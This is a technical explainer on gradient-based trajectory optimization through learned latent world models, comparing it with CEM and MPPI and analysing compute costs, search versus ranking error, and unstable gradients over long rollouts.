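# Gradient descent through learned latent dynamics as a trajectory optimizer

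## What is gradient-based planning in a learned world model?

Gradient-based planning is a way of choosing actions with a neural network that predicts their consequences. The network, called a world model, takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. The planner applies it repeatedly to forecast where a sequence of actions leads, and a cost function scores the forecast, for example by the remaining distance to a goal. Because the network is differentiable, the planner can compute the gradient of the cost with respect to each action. It changes the actions slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, then forecasts again and repeats, while the network's weights stay fixed. Engineers would call this trajectory optimization, since it adjusts the whole sequence at once with no guarantee that the result is feasible. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding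 Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang et al., 2025) acknowledges this but keeps the word "planning" because it is widely used.

Most current systems search for actions without computing derivatives. They draw hundreds of candidate action sequences at random, score each with the model, and draw more near the best ones. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that gradient descent had produced worse results than these methods, even though it seems to make more efficient use of a differentiable model.

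### The planning problem

One example is Push-T, a simulated task common in robot learning, in which a pusher moves over a flat surface and shoves a T-shaped block. In the version used in *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the planner receives an image of the current scene and an image of the goal, and has 25 moves to bring both the block and the pusher to the positions shown in the goal image. The pusher cannot grip the block, so a slightly different point of contact may turn the block when it should move straight.

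An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, most of them irrelevant to the push. An encoder $E$, also a neural network, compresses the image into a latent state, which is a vector or set of vectors. All prediction is done on these latent states. Zhou and colleagues use DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on unlabeled images, which produces 196 vectors of 384 numbers, one for each patch of the image. Other encoders compress the image much further. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) represents the whole Push-T scene with 192 numbers.

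The world model $f$ predicts the next latent state from the current latent state and an action. It is trained on recordings. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used 18,500 replays of expert demonstrations with various amounts of noise. Training adjusts the weights of $f$ until its prediction is close to the encoding of the actual next frame.

Planning starts from the encoded present, $z_1 = E(o_1)$, and the encoded goal, $z_g = E(o_g)$. A rollout applies the model repeatedly to a sequence of actions:

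$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, H.$$

The number of steps $H$ is the horizon. The planning cost $J$ is the number to minimize, here the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the goal:

$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_H} \; J(a_1, \dots, a_H) = \lVert z_{H+1} - z_g \rVert^2.$$

The planner changes only the actions. In the Push-T setup of Maes and colleagues, the horizon is five model steps, each covering five moves in the simulator. Each move has two coordinates, so a complete plan consists of 50 numbers, and the planner searches for values that give a low cost.

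This cost ignores everything before the last step, so the pusher can first move away from the goal and around the block. Agrawal and colleagues also reward intermediate states near the goal, and others measure distance by summing absolute differences instead of squared ones. In tasks that come with a reward signal, the planning cost is the negative of the predicted total reward.

### Gradient descent, CEM and MPPI

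The gradient planner fits in four lines:

```
a ← random action sequence of length H
repeat N times:
    roll out the model on a, and compute the cost J(a)
    a ← a − η · ∂J/∂a
```

Here η is the step size, and the derivative in the last line comes from backpropagation through all H applications of the model. Training a network also uses backpropagation, but it updates the weights while the data stay fixed. The actions must be continuous, because the cost has no gradient with respect to a discrete choice such as "left" or "right". Implementations differ in minor details. Terver and colleagues, for instance, run 500 steps by default and add a little random noise to the actions after each one to help the plan escape shallow local minima of the cost.

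The cross-entropy method, or CEM, is a sampling planner: it uses the model only to score candidates.

```
μ, σ ← 0, 1   (a mean and a spread for every action coordinate)
repeat N times:
    draw K action sequences from Normal(μ, σ²), roll out and score each
    μ, σ ← mean and spread of the lowest-cost sequences
```

CEM uses the final mean as the plan. For Push-T, Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences per round, keep the best 30, and run up to 30 rounds, or up to 9,000 rollouts per plan. They warn that CEM may settle on a suboptimal plan and struggles when the action space is large.

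Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, replaces the hard cut between kept and discarded candidates with a weighted average:

```
μ ← 0
repeat N times:
    draw K action sequences around μ, roll out and score each
    μ ← average of the sequences, weighted by exp(−J / τ)
```

A small temperature τ gives nearly all the weight to the best candidates, while a large one gives mediocre candidates some weight too. Practical versions may also refit the spread, as CEM does.

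The argument for using gradients is that each rollout yields a direction of improvement for every coordinate of the plan, rather than the single number a sampler gets for each candidate. An extra action dimension therefore adds only one component to the derivative, whereas the volume a sampler has to cover grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) repeats this argument from earlier work. The argument applies only to local improvement, because a gradient describes the slope at the current plan, while random candidates land in many different places on the cost surface. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) attributes the popularity of the sampling methods CEM and MPPI to the jagged cost surfaces and poorly scaled derivatives that long rollouts produce.

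### Replanning

All three planners usually run inside a loop called model predictive control, or MPC. The agent plans H steps ahead, executes the first action or few, encodes a new image and plans again. Each new plan starts from a latent state computed from an observation instead of a predicted one, so prediction errors have less time to accumulate. How much this helps depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues found that, with CEM as the planner, replanning raised success from 86% to 90% on Push-T and from 74% to 96% on a task in which an agent has to pass through a door in a wall.

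Agents differ in how much of each plan they carry out before replanning. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) execute one action on a real robot arm before replanning, while Maes and colleagues execute all 25 moves. A reported success rate therefore depends on both the planner and the replanning schedule, and frequent replanning can hide substantial weaknesses in individual plans.

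### Planning an action sequence and training a policy

Backpropagation through a world model can also be used to train a policy, which is easy to confuse with gradient-based planning. The Dreamer family of reinforcement-learning agents trains a policy that is a second neural network mapping a state directly to an action. During training, the policy acts inside imagined rollouts of the world model, and gradients of the predicted return can flow back through those rollouts into the policy's weights. At decision time, the policy computes an action in one pass, without a search.

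Gradient-based planning does not require a policy. The gradient updates a plan for the current state and goal, and the agent discards that plan after acting. According to Spieler and Behnke, a trained policy takes little compute to run but is fixed after training and often generalizes poorly, while a planner must search at every decision but can take up a new goal without retraining. Model errors also affect the two methods differently. Policy training averages gradients over many imagined states, whereas a planner descends the surface of a single objective, including every local irregularity the model creates there.

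Hybrids exist. A learned policy can propose the action sequence from which the planner starts, in which case it is called a policy prior.

### JEPA-style models

Much recent work on planning in latent space uses joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to predict the embedding of an observation (the encoder's output) without reconstructing the pixels. Assran and colleagues explain the reason with the example of a field. A model trained to predict pixels has to predict the exact position of each blade of grass, which is unpredictable, while an embedding can leave out such detail.

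The same freedom can lead to collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector. Prediction is then perfect but useless for planning, because every action sequence would appear to reach the goal exactly. Some JEPA models avoid collapse by freezing a pretrained encoder. LeWorldModel trains its encoder from scratch and adds a penalty that pushes the embeddings toward a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions.

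Terver and colleagues define JEPA world models narrowly. The dynamics model is trained only on prediction error in embedding space, with no image reconstruction, reward prediction, or value or policy network. This excludes Dreamer, its predecessor PlaNet, and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. The planner therefore has little besides distance in the embedding to use as its cost. Nothing in the training makes that distance equal to the effort of getting from one state to another, so whether a falling cost means real progress has to be tested experimentally.

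Four models recur in this literature:

- DINO-WM, by Zhou and colleagues, trains a predictor on top of the frozen DINOv2 encoder and plans toward goal images, by default with CEM.
- V-JEPA 2-AC, by Assran and colleagues, adds an action-conditioned predictor, trained on under 62 hours of robot video, to a frozen encoder that had learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It controls robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in its training data, using CEM and the sum of absolute differences as its cost.
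- LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues, is a small JEPA of 15 million parameters that learns encoder and predictor together from pixels on a single graphics processor.
- TD-MPC2, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), predicts embeddings too, but also rewards, long-run value and a policy prior, and it plans with MPPI.

TD-MPC2 falls outside the strict definition, and its extra predictions change the planning problem. The planner maximizes

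$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H),$$

where time runs from the present state $z_0$, $R$ is the predicted reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one, and $Q$ estimates all the reward still to come after the horizon. With a good $Q$, a horizon of three steps can serve a task that lasts hundreds. A JEPA planner with only a goal image has no such estimate and has to reach the goal, or a subgoal that someone supplies, within the horizon or over several rounds of replanning.

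### Origins

The method is older than learned models. In a paper on optimal flight paths, Kelley (1960) heuristically extended gradient descent to problems in which the path must obey a known system of differential equations. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) replaced the known equations with a learned network. Another network proposed a plan, and gradient descent through a chain of copies of the world model improved it. Researchers are now testing this combination of policy prior and gradient planner again.

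LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, made planning of this kind the center of a design for autonomous agents. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, and a cost module scores them. At inference time, an actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost consists of an intrinsic cost, which covers basic drives and behavioral constraints, and a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. The gradient of the cost can flow back through the other modules for planning.

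The behavioral constraints are what LeCun has since called guardrails. In the notation used above, the planner minimizes

$$J_{\text{task}} + \sum_i w_i \, G_i,$$

where each guardrail cost $G_i$ grows when the forecast contains something forbidden and $w_i$ sets its weight. A Push-T guardrail might penalize any forecast in which the pusher leaves the table. The attraction is that designers can change the constraint without retraining the world model, and that it bears on every plan, including plans for goals that nobody foresaw.

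LeCun presents the architecture as a route to machines that people can control and steer. Steven Byrnes responded in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that it might be one, but only if somebody first solves a hard technical problem centered on what to write into the intrinsic cost. Another difficulty remains even if the cost is right, because the planner evaluates it on predicted states, and the predictions can be wrong.

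### Search error and ranking error

A plan can turn out badly for two quite different reasons. Take three plans for Push-T, with invented costs:

| Plan | Cost predicted by the model | Cost in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A: moves the block partway | 4 | 5 |
| B: brings the block close to the goal | 2 | 3 |
| C: reaches the goal in the forecast, but the pusher slips off the block | 1 | 9 |

Suppose the planner stops at A. The model scores C three points better, so the planner has a search error of 3, the shortfall from missing the model's top-scoring sequence. A more thorough planner finds C and has no search error. But C has a cost of 9 in the simulator, while B has a cost of 3. This shortfall of 6 is ranking error, which arises when the model ranks a sequence first even though another does better in the environment.

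Here the better search produces the worse outcome. In the simulator, A falls short of the best plan by 2, and that sum splits into the ranking error and the effect of having missed C:

$$5 - 3 = (9 - 3) + (5 - 9) = 6 - 4.$$

The optimizer avoided a 4-point loss because it failed to find the plan the model ranked highest. If the model had ranked the plans correctly, the same search failure could only have made the result worse.

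Agrawal and colleagues measure a related quantity, the model-simulator gap, which is a plan's cost in the simulator minus the cost the model predicts. The gap is 1 for A and B and 8 for C. A large gap is a warning sign, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model ranks plans incorrectly. If every plan cost 8 points more in the simulator than the model predicted, the plan with the lowest predicted cost would still be the best one. The gap does harm when it differs between plans and the planner can find the plans whose costs the model underestimates most.

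A planner can be a "strong optimizer" in two senses. It may be good at lowering the model's cost, which depends only on search error, or good at bringing about the outcome that the cost stands for, which also depends on ranking error. A success rate doesn't show which error caused a failure, so when an agent fails to place the block, the experimenter has to compare the predicted cost of its plan with that of the best plan any method can find, and then with the plan's cost in the simulator. More steps or a better starting point can reduce search error, while a better model or tighter limits on the search can reduce ranking error. Both errors also affect guardrail costs, since a weak planner may not find a plan that respects them and a strong one may find a plan that respects them only in the model's forecast.

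## How is the gradient of a plan computed, and what does it cost?

A gradient planner's remaining search error depends on the direction of its steps and how many it can take within its compute budget. It computes each direction with one backward pass through the rollout.

### The backward pass

Two matrices describe how the model's prediction responds to small changes at step $t$:

$$A_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}(z_t, a_t), \qquad B_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}(z_t, a_t).$$

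The state Jacobian $A_t$ contains the partial derivatives of the predicted next state with respect to the current state, and the action Jacobian $B_t$ contains those with respect to the action. For LeWorldModel on Push-T, $A_t$ is 192 by 192 and $B_t$ is 192 by 10, since each model step takes ten action numbers.

Let $\lambda_t$ be the derivative of the planning cost with respect to $z_t$. At the end of the rollout it follows directly from the squared distance:

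$$\lambda_{H+1} = 2\,(z_{H+1} - z_g).$$

A small change $\delta$ in $z_t$ changes the next state by $A_t\delta$, and so changes the cost by $\lambda_{t+1}^\top A_t \delta$. The same reasoning holds for a change in the action, with $B_t$ in place of $A_t$. This gives the backward recursion:

$$\lambda_t = A_t^\top \lambda_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial a_t} = B_t^\top \lambda_{t+1}.$$

Substituting the recursion into itself gives the gradient of any single action:

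$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_t} = B_t^\top \, A_{t+1}^\top A_{t+2}^\top \cdots A_H^\top \; 2\,(z_{H+1} - z_g).$$

The number of state Jacobians multiplied together in an action's gradient falls from $H-1$ for the first action to zero for the last. Over a long horizon, the product in the first action's gradient can vanish or explode.

Automatic differentiation multiplies a vector by each transposed Jacobian, layer by layer, without building the Jacobian itself. It uses values stored during the rollout. It also works with predictors that take several recent states as input, such as the three-state history that Agrawal and colleagues use for Push-T. Each state then directly influences up to three later predictions, and $\lambda_t$ is the sum of their contributions.

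Using a different distance measure changes only the starting vector, $\lambda_{H+1}$. With the sum of absolute differences, this vector contains only the signs of the errors, so it does not shrink as the plan nears the goal.

### A two-step example

Take a model whose states and actions are single numbers, $z' = 1.2z + a$. The state starts at 0, the goal is 1, and the initial plan sets both actions to 0. The rollout stays at 0, so the cost is 1. Every $A_t$ equals 1.2 and every $B_t$ equals 1, which makes the backward pass short:

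$$\begin{aligned}
\lambda_3 &= 2\,(0 - 1) = -2, & \partial J/\partial a_2 &= \lambda_3 = -2.0,\\
\lambda_2 &= 1.2 \times (-2) = -2.4, & \partial J/\partial a_1 &= \lambda_2 = -2.4.
\end{aligned}$$

The first action has the larger gradient because the model multiplies its effect by 1.2 on the way to the final state. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient gives the actions (0.24, 0.20). The new rollout ends at 1.2 × 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.488, and the cost falls from 1 to about 0.26. A second step lowers the cost to about 0.07.

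In this linear model, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to the goal by $1 - 4.88\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$, each step roughly halves the distance. At $\eta = 0.5$, the factor is −1.44, so each step overshoots the goal and leaves the plan farther from it than before.

### Optimizer and step size

Learned models have no such formula, and a step size that suits one task may be far too large for another. Most recent planners use Adam, which keeps a running average of each coordinate's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Adam's first update moves every coordinate by the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the example plan would move to (0.1, 0.1).

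Typical settings are similar. Agrawal and colleagues take 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.2. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) uses a rate of 0.1, and *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) takes 50 steps at 0.1 and adds noise with standard deviation 0.05 to the actions. Adam rarely moves a coordinate by much more than the learning rate in one step, so the number of steps also limits how far the search can go. Without the noise, 50 steps at 0.1 can move each coordinate of an action about 5 units from its starting value.

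Some planners control the length of a step directly. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) adds short gradient searches to a CEM planner and rescales every gradient to a fixed length, so that the root-mean-square change in the coordinates is $\alpha$. The size of a step then doesn't depend on how steep the cost function is. *Semantic World Models* (2025), in which the model scores a plan by answering questions about its outcome, shortens only gradients whose norm exceeds a maximum.

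A third option is to estimate the curvature of the cost function. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, use L-BFGS, which infers curvature from past gradients and searches along each proposed direction for a suitable step length. Their planner, LEAP, runs on published LeWorldModel checkpoints and adds a second cost term that compares a decoded estimate of the final physical state with the goal.

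Ten L-BFGS iterations gave an average success rate of 96.5% over four tasks, against 93.0% for 20 Adam steps. Doubling the L-BFGS iterations to 20 lowered the average to 91.0%, mostly because success on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, fell from 92% to 78%. Doubling the Adam steps made little difference. Pham and Bera chose their final setting from these same trials, 50 per task, so its margin is probably somewhat overstated. The drop on Reacher, seven trials out of 50, is harder to dismiss and suggests that extra steps can reduce success.

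### Action limits

Gradient descent by itself can produce actions that exceed the motors' limits. Cai and colleagues clip the actions to the allowed range after every gradient step. Pham and Bera clip each plan only after L-BFGS finishes, because clipping between iterations would alter its path, and then score the clipped plan again.

Clipping the actions after every descent step can give a different plan from clipping them once at the end. Suppose that no action in the two-step example may exceed 0.46. Unrestricted descent from zero ends at about (0.49, 0.41), and clipping this plan gives (0.46, 0.41), which reaches only 0.96. With clipping after every descent step, descent keeps raising the second action until the plan reaches the goal, at about (0.46, 0.45).

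### Where the search starts

The example has infinitely many solutions, because any pair with $1.2a_1 + a_2 = 1$ reaches the goal. Descent starting at (1, 0) converges to about (0.90, −0.08), which is very different from the plan it finds when it starts at zero. With a learned model, different starting points can also lead to plans of different quality.

Agrawal and colleagues draw the initial actions from a Gaussian distribution, while *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* sets them to zero. Starting from zero makes the result repeatable. If the training pipeline has centered the actions, zero is also the average recorded action, which is a fairly safe place to start.

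Starting from several initial plans makes the result depend less on any one of them. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) provides a software library for world-model research whose gradient solver can refine multiple initial plans in parallel and return the one with the lowest predicted cost. Pham and Bera start from the output of a trained network and add perturbed copies of it. They use 32 candidates on Push-T but only one on a task with a robot arm and a cube.

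Under MPC, the optimizer can also start from the previous plan. After executing the first action, the agent can shift the remaining actions forward one step and fill the last slot, for instance by repeating the final action. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) does this with the sampling distribution of iCEM, a version of CEM that also carries good candidates over from one plan to the next. Reusing the plan saves computation when the scene has changed roughly as predicted, but it also keeps the search close to any mistake in the old plan. Cai and colleagues instead start each decision from the actions a learned policy proposes.

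### Cost on the last step or on every step

A cost that includes intermediate states adds a term to the backward recursion. Agrawal and colleagues use what they call the Weighted Goal Loss:

$$J_{\text{WGL}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=2}^{H+1} w_t\,\lVert z_t - z_g\rVert^2, \qquad
\lambda_t = \frac{2w_t}{H}(z_t - z_g) + A_t^\top\lambda_{t+1}.$$

Each action now also receives a gradient from the state immediately after it. This gradient passes through $B_t$ but no state Jacobians, so early actions get a more direct signal than they would from the final state alone.

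The extra terms also change which plan is best. If the two-step example weights both predicted states equally, the optimum becomes (1, −0.2), which reaches the goal on the first step and then stays there. Including a term for every step favors early arrival, which can be a disadvantage when the agent has to make a detour.

Agrawal and colleagues choose the weights by task. For PointMaze, where a ball rolls through a maze, and for the task with a door in a wall, the weights double at each step, so at a horizon of five the final state has about 52% of the total weight. For Push-T the weights halve at each step, so the final state has only 3%. This is surprising because the pusher may have to go around the block. The weights may favor early states because the agent executes only the first of its five planned actions before replanning, so the early states are the ones it actually visits.

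Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, identify this mismatch as a source of failure in LeWorldModel-type models. If the agent executes only $K$ of $H$ planned steps, a cost on step $H$ scores a step that the controller never directly executes. Scoring the state at the end of the executed steps instead repaired performance on Push-T and a two-room navigation task, and costs on every step helped substantially across a broader set of tasks. Poor results under a last-step cost are therefore weak evidence that the model itself is bad.

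### Discrete actions

Gradient descent can choose among discrete actions if the planner first relaxes them into mixtures. *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions* (Henaff, Whitney and LeCun, 2017) encodes each of $d$ possible actions as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The planner optimizes an unrestricted vector $x_t$ and feeds the model the softmax of $x_t$, a set of positive weights that sum to one. When descent ends, the planner rounds each set of weights to the nearest discrete action.

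Descent may stop at a mixture of actions, such as 60% north and 40% east, that was absent from the model's training data. The model's prediction for that mixture can be badly wrong, and the plan may behave very differently once it is rounded to valid actions. Henaff and colleagues addressed this by adding Gaussian noise to the action vectors while training the model. The noise smoothed the planning objective between valid actions and drew the search toward them.

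On 8-by-8 grid mazes, the planner succeeded in 94.0% of trials when the model was trained with noise and in 25.6% when it was trained without noise. On 16-by-16 mazes, the success rates were 66.4% and 7.8%. Without noise, the optimized vectors resembled no training input, and the model greatly overestimated their reward. The gradient that the relaxation provides is therefore useful only if the model's predictions are reasonable for inputs between the actions it was trained on.

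Maes and colleagues' library includes a method derived from this one. It optimizes the weights directly and projects them to the nearest valid set after each step. For example, the projection turns (0.7, 0.5, −0.1) into (0.6, 0.4, 0). Unlike a softmax, a projection can set an action's weight to exactly zero. The library also has a version of CEM that avoids mixtures by sampling discrete actions.

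### One gradient or many samples

A single backward pass computes all $H \times d$ partial derivatives for a plan of $H$ actions with $d$ coordinates each. For a 50-number Push-T plan, this takes as much compute as one or two rollouts. Without backpropagation, a planner could estimate the same gradient by changing one number at a time and repeating the rollout, which would take 50 extra rollouts.

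A sampler has to search the same $H \times d$-dimensional space using only the score of each sequence. Trying just two values for each of 50 coordinates would require about $10^{15}$ sequences. CEM can plan for Push-T with 9,000 rollouts, without covering the space, because it only needs some samples in each round to score better than the current average. This becomes less likely as dimensions are added.

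Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti (2020), in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, tested how the number of action dimensions affects planning, using a simulated mass that has to move past a soft obstacle. CEM's reward dropped markedly as they increased the number from 2 to 20. Their gradient planner used the exact derivatives of the simulation, which a planner with a learned model doesn't have.

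Gradient steps must run one after another, since each starts from the actions that the previous step produced. At a horizon of five, the 100 steps used by Agrawal and colleagues require 500 forward and 500 backward passes through the model, all in sequence. Their CEM planner needs only 150 sequential forward passes, because each of its 30 rounds scores 300 candidates in parallel.

Computing gradients also takes more memory than sampling. A sampler can discard the network's intermediate values as soon as it has the next state, whereas a gradient planner keeps them until the backward pass. Pham and Bera note that memory grows with the number of candidates, the horizon and the width of the model. A planner can save memory by storing only the latent states and recomputing the rest, which adds roughly one forward pass per step.

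### Matching compute budgets

A fair comparison has to put gradients and samples on one scale. Cai and colleagues count one unit for a candidate rollout and three for a gradient evaluation, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. In each of four rounds, their planner samples 192 candidates, takes two gradient steps from each of the best eight, and rescores the results. With one unit for the initial plan, the total is

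$$1 + 4\,[192 + 8\,(2 \times 3 + 1)] = 993.$$

The matching CEM planner scores 248 candidates per round, which also gives $1 + 4 \times 248 = 993$. The gradient steps and rescoring must therefore achieve more than 56 additional samples would.

The usual estimate of two units for a backward pass comes from training, where the pass computes derivatives with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. A planner needs only the derivatives with respect to inputs, so the estimate probably overstates the arithmetic its gradients require. For a network of dense layers, the figure is closer to one unit.

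Applying it to other experiments shows how unequal their budgets are. The figures are for one planning problem:

| Experiment | Planner with gradients | Units | CEM | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues, simulated tasks | 100 steps on one plan | 300 | 30 rounds of 300 | 9,000 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, human body poses | 50 steps on one plan | 150 | 10 rounds of 128 | 1,280 |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues, simulated mass | 10 steps on 20 plans | 600 | 10 rounds of 20 | 200 |
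| Cai and colleagues | samples and gradient steps | 993 | 4 rounds of 248 | 993 |

CEM's budget is 30 times the gradient planner's in the first row and one third of it in the third row. The experiment with the simulated mass gave both planners the same number of plans and iterations, so CEM's disadvantage there may come partly from having less compute.

Planners that use the same number of units can take different amounts of time. At 993 units, Cai and colleagues measured a median decision time of 8 milliseconds with samples alone and 41 milliseconds with gradient steps, because the GPU scored each round of samples in one batch but had to finish each gradient step before starting the next. When they planned for 32 episodes at once, the larger batches slowed the sampler about threefold and hardly affected the gradient planner, which then took only 1.6 or 1.7 times as long as the sampler.

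Larger models or far more samples can reverse the order. In *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, CEM needed at least 200 samples and ten rounds for strong results, which made it roughly ten times slower than gradient descent. The comparison therefore depends on the hardware and on how many rollouts fit into a batch, and a count of units doesn't account for either.

Iteration counts and nominal budgets don't always match the number of evaluations performed. L-BFGS may evaluate the cost function several times within one iteration, which is why Pham and Bera report measured time instead. In *When More Planning Hurts*, an iCEM setting with a nominal budget of 300 trajectories evaluates 295 for the first plan and 298 for later ones, because it rescores the three candidates carried over from the previous plan.

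Tuning also takes compute, which a matched planning budget doesn't count. Cai and colleagues chose among six settings of the initial sampling spread for CEM, but among 30 combinations of spread and step size for the planner with gradients. *When More Planning Hurts* tests three settings each for Adam and iCEM on four scenes. For each planner, it picks the setting with the most successes, or the faster one if there is a tie. This treats the two planners equally, but with only four trials per setting, one lucky success can determine which setting is chosen.

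## When do gradients through a rollout become unreliable?

Gradient steps are not all equally useful. Backpropagation returns the exact derivative of the predicted cost, apart from rounding, but that derivative can be a poor guide to how the cost changes when a planner moves the actions by a finite amount. The product of Jacobians can make the cost extremely steep in some directions and almost flat in others. In a chaotic system, tiny changes in the actions reverse the slope. When a pusher touches a block, the outcome can jump even though the slope is zero on both sides of the jump. Much of the evidence on these problems comes from physics simulators and only partly applies to learned models.

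### Exploding and vanishing products

Psenka and colleagues prove how quickly the cost steepens in a linear model, $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t$. A mode of such a model is a combination of the state's coordinates, with weights of unit length, that every step multiplies by a fixed factor $\lambda$. Suppose that $|\lambda|$ is above 1 and that a unit change in some action shifts the mode by $\mu > 0$. The largest curvature $L$ of the planning cost, as a function of the actions, then satisfies

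$$L \;\ge\; 2\mu^2\,|\lambda|^{2(H-1)}.$$

The proof uses only the first action. Changing it by one unit shifts the mode by $\mu$ after one step and by $\mu|\lambda|^{H-1}$ after the last step. The cost is a squared distance, so its curvature in the direction of the first action is at least twice the square of the final shift.

The model $z' = 1.2z + a$ had a curvature of 4.88 over two steps. Over 50 steps the curvature is

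$$2\sum_{k=0}^{49} 1.2^{2k} \approx 3.8\times 10^8.$$

Now add a second mode, $y' = 0.5y + b$, with its own input $b$ and its own goal of 1. Gradient descent is stable only if the step size stays below $2/L$, which gives very different limits for the two modes:

| Mode | Shift in the final state per unit of the first action | Curvature | Step size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z' = 1.2z + a$ | 7,600 | 3.8 × 10⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
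| $y' = 0.5y + b$ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.7 | 0.75 |

No single step size suits both $y$ and $z$. A step size of 0.1 shrinks the distance from $y$ to its goal by 27% per step, but multiplies the distance for $z$ by about 38 million. At the largest step size that keeps $z$ stable, $y$ needs about 49 million steps to cover half the distance to its goal.

The gradient with respect to the first input $b$ has correctly vanished in this example, because a push that halves at every step has no noticeable effect after 50 steps. A vanishing gradient is harmful when the early action still matters in the environment but the model's Jacobians make its influence fade.

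Adam's rescaling partly fixes the mismatch. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update raises each of the 50 inputs $a$ by 0.1, and $z$ ends at about 4,550 instead of 1. A learning rate of 0.00002 avoids the overshoot, but then $y$ needs at least 25,000 steps. That is far fewer than 49 million, but still far more than the 50 or 100 that planners usually take. Adam also rescales individual coordinates, not combinations of them, so it can't rescale the modes separately if the same motor drives both. L-BFGS could solve this problem in a few steps because the curvature is the same everywhere.

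Some of the difficulty comes from the task, not the optimizer. An error of 0.001 in the first action changes the final $z$ by 7.6, so even a perfect 50-step plan would need replanning along the way. Having each application of the model cover five moves, as DINO-WM does, does not help, because the factor per application rises from 1.2 to about 2.5. Psenka and colleagues show that the bound no longer grows with the horizon if the planner optimizes the intermediate states as well as the actions.

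### Chaotic rollouts

In the linear example, the gradient is huge but points the right way. Chaos is worse because the direction becomes useless too. For example, if a dial's angle doubles at every step and the first action sets the starting angle $\theta$, the cost after 20 doublings might be $1 - \cos(2^{20}\theta)$, which always lies between 0 and 2. Its slope reaches about a million and changes sign every three millionths of a radian. A longer step lands on an unrelated part of the cost surface, and rescaling the gradient doesn't help.

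Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *PIPPS*, found this behavior in a learned model. Their task was to move a cart back and forth to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. They modeled the dynamics with Gaussian processes, a regression method that also estimates uncertainty, and trained a policy on simulated rollouts of three seconds at ten steps per second. To inspect the cost surface, they fixed the random numbers, changed the policy's parameters along a random line, and computed the gradient from 1,000 rollouts at each point. The gradient was accurate at one end of the line, but its variance was about 400,000 times larger at the other, where descent would have been a random walk. An accurate estimate there would have taken some 400 million rollouts.

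The underlying objective was nevertheless smooth. Parmas and colleagues estimated its slope in two other ways, which agreed with each other. One used cost differences over steps too large for the fine roughness to matter, and the other used an estimator that avoids multiplying derivatives along the rollout. In one version of the task, training with the second estimator produced successful policies in 96% of 100 runs, compared with 74% for backpropagation through the rollouts. Backpropagation's success rate fell to 23% when the random numbers were fixed throughout training, so that it gave the exact gradient of a deterministic function. That setting is the closest to planning by gradient descent through a deterministic world model, though fixing the random numbers also biases the objective.

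In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) saw the same pattern in a hand-written simulator. They trained a network to control the Ant, a four-legged robot in the Brax physics engine. With randomness fixed, the loss was smooth for short rollouts but became highly irregular as they added steps. Averaging over random seeds made the loss smooth again, but the gradient's variance still grew exponentially with rollout length. Backpropagating through 400 steps never produced a useful policy, even after an extensive search over settings. Cutting the backward pass into shorter segments worked, but only for a narrow range of segment lengths.

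They traced the growth to the state Jacobians. A randomly initialized policy gave many eigenvalues larger than 1 in size, and the product of the Jacobians grew exponentially. When they multiplied the policy's initial weights by 0.01, most eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the explosion disappeared. Eigenvalues of single steps can mislead, however, when the Jacobian changes from step to step. The matrices

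$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

have no eigenvalue except zero, but applying them in turn can quadruple a displacement every two steps. The product is therefore the better thing to measure, and Metz and colleagues measured it too.

Both experiments optimized policies, which limits what they imply for planning. A policy reacts to the state, so each step multiplies a displacement by the matrix $A_t + B_tK_t$, where $K_t$ is the derivative of the policy's action with respect to the state. For a fixed action sequence, the matrix is $A_t$. Feedback can remove an instability. In the example, the policy $a = -0.7z$ reduces the factor from 1.2 to 0.5. A badly chosen policy can also create an instability that the dynamics alone lack, as the Ant's random initialization may have done. A fixed sequence has no feedback, so neither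 effect occurs.

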